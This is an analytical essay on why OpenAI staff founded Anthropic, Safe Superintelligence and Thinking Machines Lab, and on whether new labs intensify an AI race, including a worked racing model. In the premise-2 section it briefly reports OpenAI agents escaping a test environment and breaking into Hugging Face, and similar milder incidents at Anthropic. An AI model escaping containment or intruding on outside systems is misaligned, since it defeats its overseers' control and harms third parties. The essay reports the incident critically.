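# Leaving OpenAI to found a new AI lab: the safety case and the racing objection

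## Who left OpenAI, what they founded and the reasons they gave

Since 2020, senior people at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, have left to start their own AI companies, including Anthropic (2021), Safe Superintelligence (2024) and Thinking Machines Lab (2025). The founders often gave safety as a reason. Critics answer that each new company, however sincere its founders, adds a competitor to a race that makes AI more dangerous.

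A frontier lab is a company that trains, or is trying to train, the most capable general AI models of its time. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as writing software or planning an experiment, not how safely it does it. Racing means developers move faster or take less care because they fear a rival will beat them, even if they wish everyone would slow down.

The idea of founding a new lab as a check on an existing one predates Anthropic. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that AI was almost certainly coming anyway and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first" (reproduced from court records in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). That December they became co-chairs of OpenAI, a new non-profit whose founding statement promised an institution that would put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest" (OpenAI, 2015).

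### Anthropic

On December 29, 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. Amodei had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT, and had set the lab's research direction with Ilya Sutskever. His sister Daniela, vice president of safety and policy, also left, and at least nine other employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Sources differ on how many of them were founders. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, gives seven. Seven founders also control Anthropic's votes under its 2026 stock-market filing, but Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, points out that they do not include Mann, whom the company still considers it fair to call a cofounder.

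Anthropic introduced itself to the public on May 28, 2021, when it announced a $124 million Series A, an early round of outside investment (Anthropic, 2021). Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, took part. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic (2026) describes that purpose as securing the benefits of AI and mitigating its risks.

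Anthropic's launch statement did not mention catastrophe or criticize OpenAI. Dario Amodei said the goal was research that would lead to "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", so it combined capabilities and safety from the start. The company would work on making large models more reliable, on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and on building human feedback into training and use. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* noted that OpenAI called itself a "research and deployment" company, while Anthropic used "safety and research". The departure had also been friendly. Amodei thanked Altman in front of the staff and told them "we share the same goal", and OpenAI said his new project would probably do more research and less product development.

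Amodei explained his departure more fully in a 2023 interview, which Fortune printed in *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He described a group inside OpenAI with two strong beliefs. One was that models would keep improving as developers put more computing power into them. The other was that computing power alone would not give a model good values, so developers also needed alignment, the work of getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intend. He said the people who held both beliefs trusted each other and wanted to work together.

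By June 2026 the emphasis had moved from trust within the group to distrust of the people it left. In the transcript of an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Dario Amodei said the two sides had disagreed about safety, but "that alone is not sufficient to leave", since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. The deciding factor, he said, was the feeling that OpenAI's leaders were dishonest and did not hold the values they professed. He saw no point in arguing "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". Daniela Amodei put it more gently in a talk published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), saying the founders were "running towards something versus running away from something".

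People outside the founding group broadly support the Amodeis' account and add to it. Several former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with so powerful a technology. Some added that Altman and Dario Amodei did not get on. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic for a 2026 Wall Street Journal report, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. Their report is largely about conflicts over power and credit.

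In 2018, for example, Dario Amodei agreed to stay at OpenAI if Altman kept Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, from being in charge. Amodei then learned that Altman had told them they could fire him if he did a bad job. When Brockman wanted to join the language-model project, Daniela Amodei, who co-led it, offered to step down rather than have him on it. Dario Amodei was angry at being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. When Amodei was promoted to vice president in 2019, Altman assured the board by email that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. Some months later, in a meeting that ended in shouting, Altman accused the siblings of plotting against him, which they denied. At the end of 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

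These quarrels are hard to separate from the safety dispute. Someone might want to report to the board because he thinks the technology is dangerous and his chief executive unreliable, or because he wants more power. Other episodes in the same report concern the technology itself. In 2017 Brockman floated the idea of selling artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with roughly human abilities in all areas) to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo that distinguished "market" companies, which do good by selling products, from "public-good" companies, which research the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He wrote that the ideal was three parts public good to one part market. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*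 rightly notes that Hagey's reporting also contains plenty of support for the safety version of the split.

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever had been at OpenAI from the start, first as research director and later as chief scientist. He also jointly led a team working on developing smarter-than-human AI safely, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*. In November 2023, before he left, Sutskever and three other board members, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, removed Altman as chief executive. Within days Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part and called for Altman's return. Altman came back, and Toner and McCauley left the board, according to Hetzner (2024) in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*.

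The board explained itself poorly at the time, and much of what the public knows comes from testimony in 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner testified that the firing had no single cause and that the board had seen a pattern of behavior by Altman "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever told the court that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, and he had earlier said that the resulting document ran to 52 pages. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he had discussed removing Altman with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, "for a long time". He said he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman called the firing an "incredible betrayal" and testified that the board had told him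 little beyond a charge that he had been less than forthcoming, according to Quartz (2026). The Decoder notes that an internal investigation cleared him of such charges after his return.

The dispute was mainly about honesty and oversight, and indirectly about safety. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted safe AGI among those goals. He also confirmed that, after Altman's removal, the remaining board members met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, an idea he was "not excited" about.

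Sutskever left in May 2024 and said the decision was his own. Jan Leike, who led the safety team with him, resigned days later and complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever made no such complaint in his farewell. Although he had compiled 52 pages on Altman's honesty, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under Altman and the other leaders.

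On June 19, 2024, Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple. The founders disclosed no funding at first. The wiki article *Safe Superintelligence* cites a Reuters report from that September that SSI had raised $1 billion. The founders also said little about SSI's legal structure, and Hetzner could not establish whether it capped investors' profits, as OpenAI did at the time.

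Safe Superintelligence announced on its website that it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The founders planned to build it without selling other products first, an approach they called a straight shot. They intended to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while making sure that safety "always remains ahead", but they offered no measure by which an outsider could tell whether it was ahead.

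Sutskever said he meant "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'", as quoted in GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*. Trust and safety is the internet industry's name for content moderation, which keeps abuse and illegal material off a service. The nuclear comparison suggests he was worried about a system whose failure could be catastrophic, and which engineers must therefore make sound before anyone switches it on. The definition does leave out harms that already exist, such as biased or false answers, as GZERO's writer objected. The straight shot follows from the worry about catastrophe. Sutskever argued that a lab with customers ends up "stuck in a competitive rat race", which a lab with nothing to sell can avoid.

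### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati joined OpenAI in 2018 and became chief technology officer in 2022. She led the work on ChatGPT, the image generator DALL-E and the code-writing model Codex, according to a press report that Kowatek reposted. She left in September 2024 to "do her own exploration", and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, left the same month. Thinking Machines Lab Inc. launched on February 18, 2025, with both of them on its team, according to SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati launches Thinking Machines Lab* (2025). The launch coverage gave almost no detail about the company's legal form beyond the "Inc." in its name. Later in 2025, its seed round (a startup's first and normally smallest round of funding) raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, a record according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

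Two of Murati's co-founders at Thinking Machines had strong ties to safety work. Lilian Weng had been a vice president of research at OpenAI with a focus on safety. According to Contrary Research, the whole founding team, including Weng, came from OpenAI, as did 20 of the first 30 or so researchers. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founding members in 2015, left for Anthropic in August 2024, saying that he wanted to concentrate on alignment. About half a year later he left Anthropic for Thinking Machines, which he described only as "another opportunity that I found extremely compelling" in a note preserved in the forum thread *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*. Schulman clearly changed labs for safety research the first time, though he joined an existing competitor to do it, and his note about leaving Anthropic doesn't give that reason.

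In its launch text, Thinking Machines Lab said its main aim was to make AI systems "more widely understood, customizable and generally capable". Its complaints were about access and openness: scientific understanding lagged behind what the systems could do, knowledge of how to train them was concentrated in a few top labs, and ordinary users could not easily adapt them. In her own post that day, Murati listed three things the company was building, and safety was not one of them.

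Thinking Machines' launch text covers safety in one paragraph near the end. The company promised to keep "a high safety bar", which it defined as "preventing misuse of our released models while maximizing users' freedom". It also promised to share safe methods with the industry and give outside alignment researchers code and data. It argued that techniques such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and monitoring after release would teach lessons that carry over to more powerful systems. On this view, a lab learns safety by releasing products, whereas SSI's founders saw products as a distraction and a source of pressure. The company also promised models "at the frontier of capabilities", so by its own account it meets the definition of a frontier lab.

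### Four kinds of reason, and what they can prove

The founders gave four kinds of reasons: the danger of the technology, distrust of OpenAI's leaders, a different idea of what research to do, and control and credit.

| Reason | Anthropic | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of the technology | Safety research in the 2021 launch; alignment in Dario Amodei's 2023 account | The entire stated purpose | One paragraph of the launch text |
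| Distrust of leaders | Absent in 2020–21; decisive in Dario Amodei's 2026 account | Absent in 2024; prominent in Sutskever's 2026 testimony | Absent at launch; present in Murati's 2026 testimony |
| Research direction | More research, less product | Straight to superintelligence, nothing to sell before it | The main aim: AI that people can understand and adapt |
| Control and credit | In colleagues' accounts to the Wall Street Journal; the founders do not offer it | Not stated | Not stated, though Murati testified that Altman "undermined" her |

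None of the three leaders mentioned distrust when they left, but by 2026 all three had voiced it. Murati testified by video that Altman did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The founders may have held back their real reasons at first, since people who leave a powerful company usually want to part on good terms. It also emerged in 2024 that OpenAI had barred departing employees from criticizing it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. Hetzner, who reports this, does not connect it with any particular founder's farewell.

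Alternatively, the later accounts may be the less reliable ones. By June 2026 Amodei was running OpenAI's chief rival, which sold shares to the public five months later. Hagey and Jin report that people inside Anthropic spoke of a brand strategy that cast the company as the "healthy alternative". A story in which its founders walked out on dishonest men would suit that strategy whether or not it were true. People also tend to remember events as neater than they were, especially after six years. Sutskever runs a competitor too, but his testimony is somewhat stronger evidence because he gave it under oath and held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, which was unlikely to gain value from his calling its chief executive a liar.

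Private documents from the time are better evidence than farewells or interviews, and they tend to show mixed motives. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman about control of OpenAI. They feared that Musk could end up with dictatorial control of an AGI, and they told Altman that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions, and that they had kept quiet about their worries for fear of losing their partners. The email, which Internal Tech Emails also reproduces, suggests that they did care about the danger but had other motives too.

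Anthropic's safety motive looks real and probably came first, since the 2020 memo and the accounts former employees gave Nolan both support this. Resentment over power and credit was also real. Sutskever's stated reason fits the work he was already doing at OpenAI. There is little evidence that safety was the reason for founding Thinking Machines.

Whether founding the labs made AI safer depends on their counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. The founders' motives don't settle this. A sincere founder may still draw safety researchers away from the old lab and give every rival a reason to hurry, and a founder who left over a slight may run a company whose precautions others copy. Altman's 2015 email gives a reason for starting OpenAI, perhaps an honest one, but judging OpenAI's effect on the pace of AI would require knowing how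 Google would have behaved without it.

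## The case for founding another lab on grounds of safety

Anthropic has argued most fully for founding a new frontier lab to make AI safer, though it published most of the argument after the fact. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) appeared almost two years after the company's launch. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, restated the case and said more about how one lab might change the others. Neither text numbers its steps, but together they rely on six premises:

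1. Powerful AI will arrive whether or not these particular people build it.
2. The size of the risk depends on who builds it and how.
3. Useful safety research needs access to the most capable models.
4. A careful lab at the frontier changes what other labs do.
5. Founding such a lab does more good than staying at the old one or starting a non-profit.
6. The lab will keep its priorities once it needs money.

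Amodei concludes that Anthropic could make the risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. The first three premises can't establish this by themselves, because they equally support joining the most careful existing lab.

### Premise 1: someone else will build it

*Core Views* bases its forecast on scaling laws, which gave precise form to the founders' belief that more computing power would produce better models. Training a leading model in 2023 still cost far less than the Hubble telescope, so developers could spend much more. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take centuries, but that it had to prepare for the future it expected.

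"Someone else will do it" is a good argument when another group is ready to do the same thing at about the same time and joining in doesn't make that group hurry. In 2021 OpenAI and Google were both training large language models, so powerful AI was probably coming without Anthropic. But it might have come later, and a delay of even a year or two could matter a great deal to people trying to solve alignment first. The founders had also helped make their own forecast of powerful AI come true. According to *Core Views*, members of the future Anthropic team worked out the scaling laws in 2019 and then led the training of GPT-3, which gave other labs a reason to spend more.

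The reasoning can also sustain the race it describes. Suppose five labs would all like to slow down, but each carries on because it expects the others to. Their predictions are correct only because all five act on them. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers who feel caught in this way: if they stop, less conscientious people take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) rejects the premise and writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what companies find profitable.

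A defender can answer that a lab can't escape the trap just by recognizing it, because if one of the five labs quits, four remain. The labs need an agreement, and Benton points out that companies that agreed to restrain themselves could currently face antitrust liability. This is a fair answer to someone who asks an existing lab to stop on its own, but it is a weaker reason to start a sixth lab, because any agreement would then need that lab's consent too.

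In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) applies the premise to geopolitics, arguing that declining to build AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". That may be a reason for democracies to keep developing AI, but it doesn't explain why the United States needed another lab in 2021, when it already had OpenAI and Google.

### Premise 2: the risk depends on who builds it and how

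Amodei objects to picturing AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether anyone is willing to hold it back.

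He is clearly right about misuse, since two labs with equally capable models can differ a lot in what they let users do. Loss of control is harder, because even a careful lab may not know how to prevent it. *Core Views* conceded in 2023 that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had recently escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Amodei acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. Benton, who had just left Anthropic's safety team, thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as bad as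 OpenAI's partly by luck.

*Core Views* suggests when this premise holds by describing three broad possibilities. In the optimistic one, existing methods are already nearly sufficient, and a careful lab makes little difference to the risk of catastrophe. In the intermediate one, safety takes a large scientific effort that can succeed, and careful builders matter most. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, however careful its builder. Anthropic says its job would then be to gather the evidence, raise the alarm and help stop development.

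These worlds are hard to tell apart. *Core Views* warns that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and concludes that Anthropic should act as though it might be in the pessimistic one. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. That promise protects people only if a company that makes its money from AI recognizes in time that it should give up the business.

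### Premise 3: safety research needs the best models

Anthropic gives several reasons for studying the most capable models. Some dangers, such as skilled deception, may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and corrects its own answers against written principles. Researchers also need large models to learn how a method's effects change as models grow and, if large models turn out to be dangerous, to prove that they are.

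These arguments support having access to models, but founding a lab is only one way to get it. Most people use a model through an API, a connection that lets them send it requests and receive answers. A footnote in *Core Views* explains that researchers need the model itself if they want to examine its internal workings or change how it learns. But OpenAI's staff, including the people who left to found Anthropic, already had that access. Outsiders can also get much more than API access. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to its models and training processes, and proposes that every frontier lab do the same.

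The better argument for owning a lab is that it gives authority over what the lab does. An evaluator can report that a model is dangerous, but cannot postpone its release or redirect the training budget. *Core Views* says a safety-minded organization also has to know how to put new research into real systems quickly. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that the non-profit evaluator METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges means this as a criticism of Anthropic's plan, but it also helps explain why someone might want to run a lab instead of inspecting one.

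In later writing, Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning dangerous ones. He compares trying to learn from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This complicates the argument *Core Views* made in 2023, that safety research required work at the frontier. The two positions are consistent if the early models mattered mainly as a way to reach the later ones. On that reading, Anthropic spent its first years securing a place at the frontier, and a good part of the benefit to safety was still to come.

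### Premise 4: a careful lab changes the others

Anthropic uses the term "race to the top" for competition in which one lab's safety practices push others to match them. Amodei says other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and that responsible practices attract talented people whom rivals also want. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check this.

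Andy Matuschak, a researcher who published notes on *Core Views*, complained that it never explained why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Amodei's account of recruitment is a possible answer. The spread of written safety policies is a better test of whether they do, because the documents are dated.

On September 19, 2023, Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. Anthropic modeled the policy's "AI Safety Levels" on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The policy required Anthropic to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says the company published the policy partly in the hope that other labs would adopt the same standard and so start a race to the top.

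OpenAI followed on December 18 with a 27-page Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), the framework rated each danger from low to critical, before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below, and would stop developing any model whose risk it could not bring below critical. Google DeepMind presented its version on May 17, 2024, in Dragan, King and Dafoe's *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (2024). DeepMind's framework set "critical capability levels" in four areas, including biosecurity and cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*.

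Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success and says both companies adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. Governments were also asking both companies for such documents. In September 2023, the month of Anthropic's policy, Britain's technology secretary asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, did so on October 27, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists "responsible capability scaling" first among the nine areas the request covered.

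OpenAI described its coming framework in an update written for that summit and linked it to voluntary commitments it had made in July, according to AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023). Google DeepMind published its framework the week before the next summit, in Seoul. Sixteen companies promised at Seoul to publish policies of this kind, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic's own announcement credits the idea to ARC Evals, the evaluator now called METR.

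Government pressure probably explains much of the timing of other labs' safety frameworks, and imitation explains more of their content. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework and that eleven others followed, many of them modeling theirs on Anthropic's. A later edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* links to Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's and the British paper. The two influences also overlapped, since British officials described capability scaling as something several companies were already doing. Without Anthropic, ARC Evals would presumably still have proposed the idea and Britain would still have held its summit. But other labs would not have had a competitor's working example to copy, and some might have published later or written something vaguer.

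The commitments that companies did write were often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies and found their commitments too loose for a reader to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use at one of its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. If the race to the top had a strong effect, the companies should have scored much closer to that figure. They copied the idea of having a policy far more readily than each other's best rules. Williams and Freund add that imitation can also weaken policies, and worry that rivals will use Anthropic's later loosening of its policy as an excuse to loosen theirs.

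Karpf's objection would apply even if the copying had gone well. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks it is a mistake to let AI companies police themselves or design the rules that will bind them. Amodei compares his outside evaluators to supervisors inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can punish the bank. He predicts that evaluators who work beside far better-paid Anthropic staff will either apply for jobs there or be outmatched, and he compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. He also says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic.

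Amodei wants governments to require outside evaluators at every frontier lab rather than rely on voluntary practice forever, and his November essay outlines legislation. Early laws have built on the companies' policies, which Williams and Freund call a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. This answers part of Karpf's objection, since a voluntary rule can become a legal one, but it doesn't answer his worry about who writes the first draft of the rules.

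Amodei acknowledges a further drawback. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The lab's influence on its rivals' safety practices therefore has to outweigh the effect of speeding up their work, and counting published policies can't show whether it does.

### Premise 5: founding beats staying or starting a non-profit

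A researcher who stays at OpenAI can work closely with its models, but someone else makes the decisions. That was a serious drawback for the Anthropic founders, who, by Amodei's later account, did not trust OpenAI's leaders. A new company would let them make the decisions themselves, and investors would provide the money to train large models. A non-profit would have had no investors, but raising that money would have been harder.

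Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, thinks safety-minded people should now choose the non-profit. In October 2026 he addressed researchers at the labs in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He said motivated reasoning had once led him to play down warnings about AI, because he wanted to continue the work he loved. He conceded that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that their safety efforts were not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' aim of getting the next model out. He also rejected each company's belief that it must win the race because only it will use AI morally.

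Some researchers had already left. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned in September. Important staff who remained publicly endorsed his concern. Coxon had described colleagues who accepted the race as a fact and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible. Benton chose METR because he doubts that politicians will restrain the labs while nobody outside can see what is happening inside them.

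Bengio's alternative is LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025. Its central idea is a model that has no goals of its own and only makes honest predictions about the world. Such a model could speed up scientific discovery and act as an independent check on more powerful AI agents, according to Fortune (2026). Canada and Germany have given LawZero CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio says he has a plan to raise billions more.

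LawZero's government funding exceeds the $124 million Anthropic announced at its launch, which weakens the claim that only a company can pay for serious work, though costs have risen since 2021. According to the introduction to podcaster Rob Wiblin's interview with Bengio, critics think frontier models are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that LawZero's approach may arrive too late to matter. They also doubt it would be as technically sound in practice as Bengio hopes.

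Bengio's appeal doesn't show that the Anthropic founders chose wrongly in 2020. They had no LawZero to join, and the evaluator Benton chose did not yet exist. Bengio also accepts part of their reasoning, since he too concluded that existing labs would not do what was needed and started a new organization. He disagrees with them mainly about shareholders and what to build. The second disagreement may narrow, because Wiblin says in his introduction that Bengio now believes his honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. If so, LawZero may one day have to worry about speeding up its rivals as well.

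### Premise 6: the lab will keep its priorities

A frontier lab needs a great deal of money, and investors and customers provide it for their own reasons. The premise is that the founders will still hold back a profitable model, or publish an embarrassing finding, when they would lose revenue or their lead by doing so. The other premises depend on this one. If the lab's priorities change, premise 2 is no longer a reason to prefer it to its rivals, and under premise 4 those rivals have a worse example to copy.

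Matuschak complained mainly that *Core Views* said almost nothing about incentives. He wrote that founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up, and that a company claiming it will resist that pressure owes readers a long explanation. Amodei's stated plan to "build carefully and succeed commercially" assumes that the two aims are compatible, but only the company's conduct can show whether they are.

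### How the other two labs change the argument

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) accepts premises 1 and 2 in nearly the same form as Anthropic does. It also needs premise 3, because it can't build a superintelligence without training very capable models. The straight shot was supposed to make premise 6 easier to satisfy by removing pressure from customers, but SSI's investors can still grow impatient, and SSI has no product revenue to reassure them.

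SSI departs from Anthropic most on premise 4. Because SSI sells nothing and says little about its work, rivals have few practices to copy, and it has no customers who could ask other companies to match it. SSI therefore needs a different premise, that it will reach superintelligence early and safely enough to decide the outcome. This plan comes close to "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", which Amodei specifically denies is what the race to the top means. It is also more of an all-or-nothing bet, since Anthropic could fall behind and still have improved a rival's safety policy, while SSI may have changed very little if it finishes third. On premise 5, SSI's founders need to show that a secretive, investor-funded company serves safety better than a non-profit such as LawZero, which also has no products to sell.

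Thinking Machines Lab hardly relies on premise 1, because its aim of understandable, adaptable AI doesn't depend on a catastrophe being on the way. It also interprets premise 2 differently. Anthropic wants careful people to build the most powerful models, while Thinking Machines' complaint about concentrated knowledge implies that spreading it is itself a benefit. Its promise to share code and data with outside researchers also weakens Anthropic's version of premise 3, because if outsiders can do good safety work with what a company shares, fewer of them need to found labs.

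Wide access could support premise 4 as well, since other developers can adopt methods they can read and test. But if a company releases open weights, the trained parameters that let others run and alter a model, users can remove the model's safeguards and the company can't take it back. Anthropic's approach avoids that risk. Premise 6 is easier for Thinking Machines to meet in one respect, because customers pay for the customization that the company says is its purpose. But its safety promise includes both preventing misuse and preserving users' freedom, and a paying customer will usually care more about the freedom. As for premise 5, a company may well be the best way to put adaptable AI in many people's hands, but that would be a reason to found one for access, with safety as a condition on how it operates.

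## The case that new labs intensify the race

Amodei concedes that a leading lab speeds up the whole field. Critics build on that concession, arguing that a new lab gives its rivals another competitor to fear, leads to earlier releases, draws money, chips and staff into the race, and makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach.

### One more contestant

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled the objection mathematically before any of the three labs existed. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome, because its AI succeeds with probability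 s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Since dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. At µ = 1 the least skilled team can match a fully careful team of the highest skill by dropping every precaution, but at µ = 5 it would still be far behind.

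Each team picks the safety level that suits it best given what the others do. Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a successful rival. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

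The results change with what the teams know:

- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/K, up to a maximum of 1, where K = en − e + 1. The risk is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) when µ is below K, and Kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.
- If every team knows every capability, the top team chooses s = ∆/e, up to a maximum of 1, where ∆ is its lead over the second team. The risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e. Otherwise it is that amount plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

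If e = 0.5, µ = 1 and each team knows only its own capability, then K is 1.5 for two teams, and the risk is 1 − 2/(3 × 1.5), or 56%. For five teams, K is 3 and the risk is 1 − 5/(6 × 3), or 72%. The same formulas give the other figures below, which also use e = 0.5.

| What the teams know | µ | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
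| Their own capability | 1 | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 5 | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 5 | 9.7% | 14% | 22% |

An extra team usually raises the risk, but there are two exceptions. When nobody knows any capabilities and skill matters enough, all the teams choose complete safety, so adding another doesn't change the risk. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, an extra team lowers the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e = 0.5, a third team reduces the risk once µ passes about 2.7.

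AI labs can test each other's released models, so their situation is probably closest to the case where every team's capability is known, in which an extra team always adds risk. A lab founded by people who left another lab may add more risk than an ordinary entrant. It takes talent from the old lab, which can shrink the leading lab's margin, and founders who left because they distrusted their old lab's leadership feel some enmity toward it.

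However, the model leaves out differences in motive, which matter most to Anthropic's defenders. All its teams have the same motives, and none would accept losing in order to stay safe. Armstrong and colleagues therefore show what happens when another ordinary competitor enters, and a defender can reply that Anthropic was not meant to be one.

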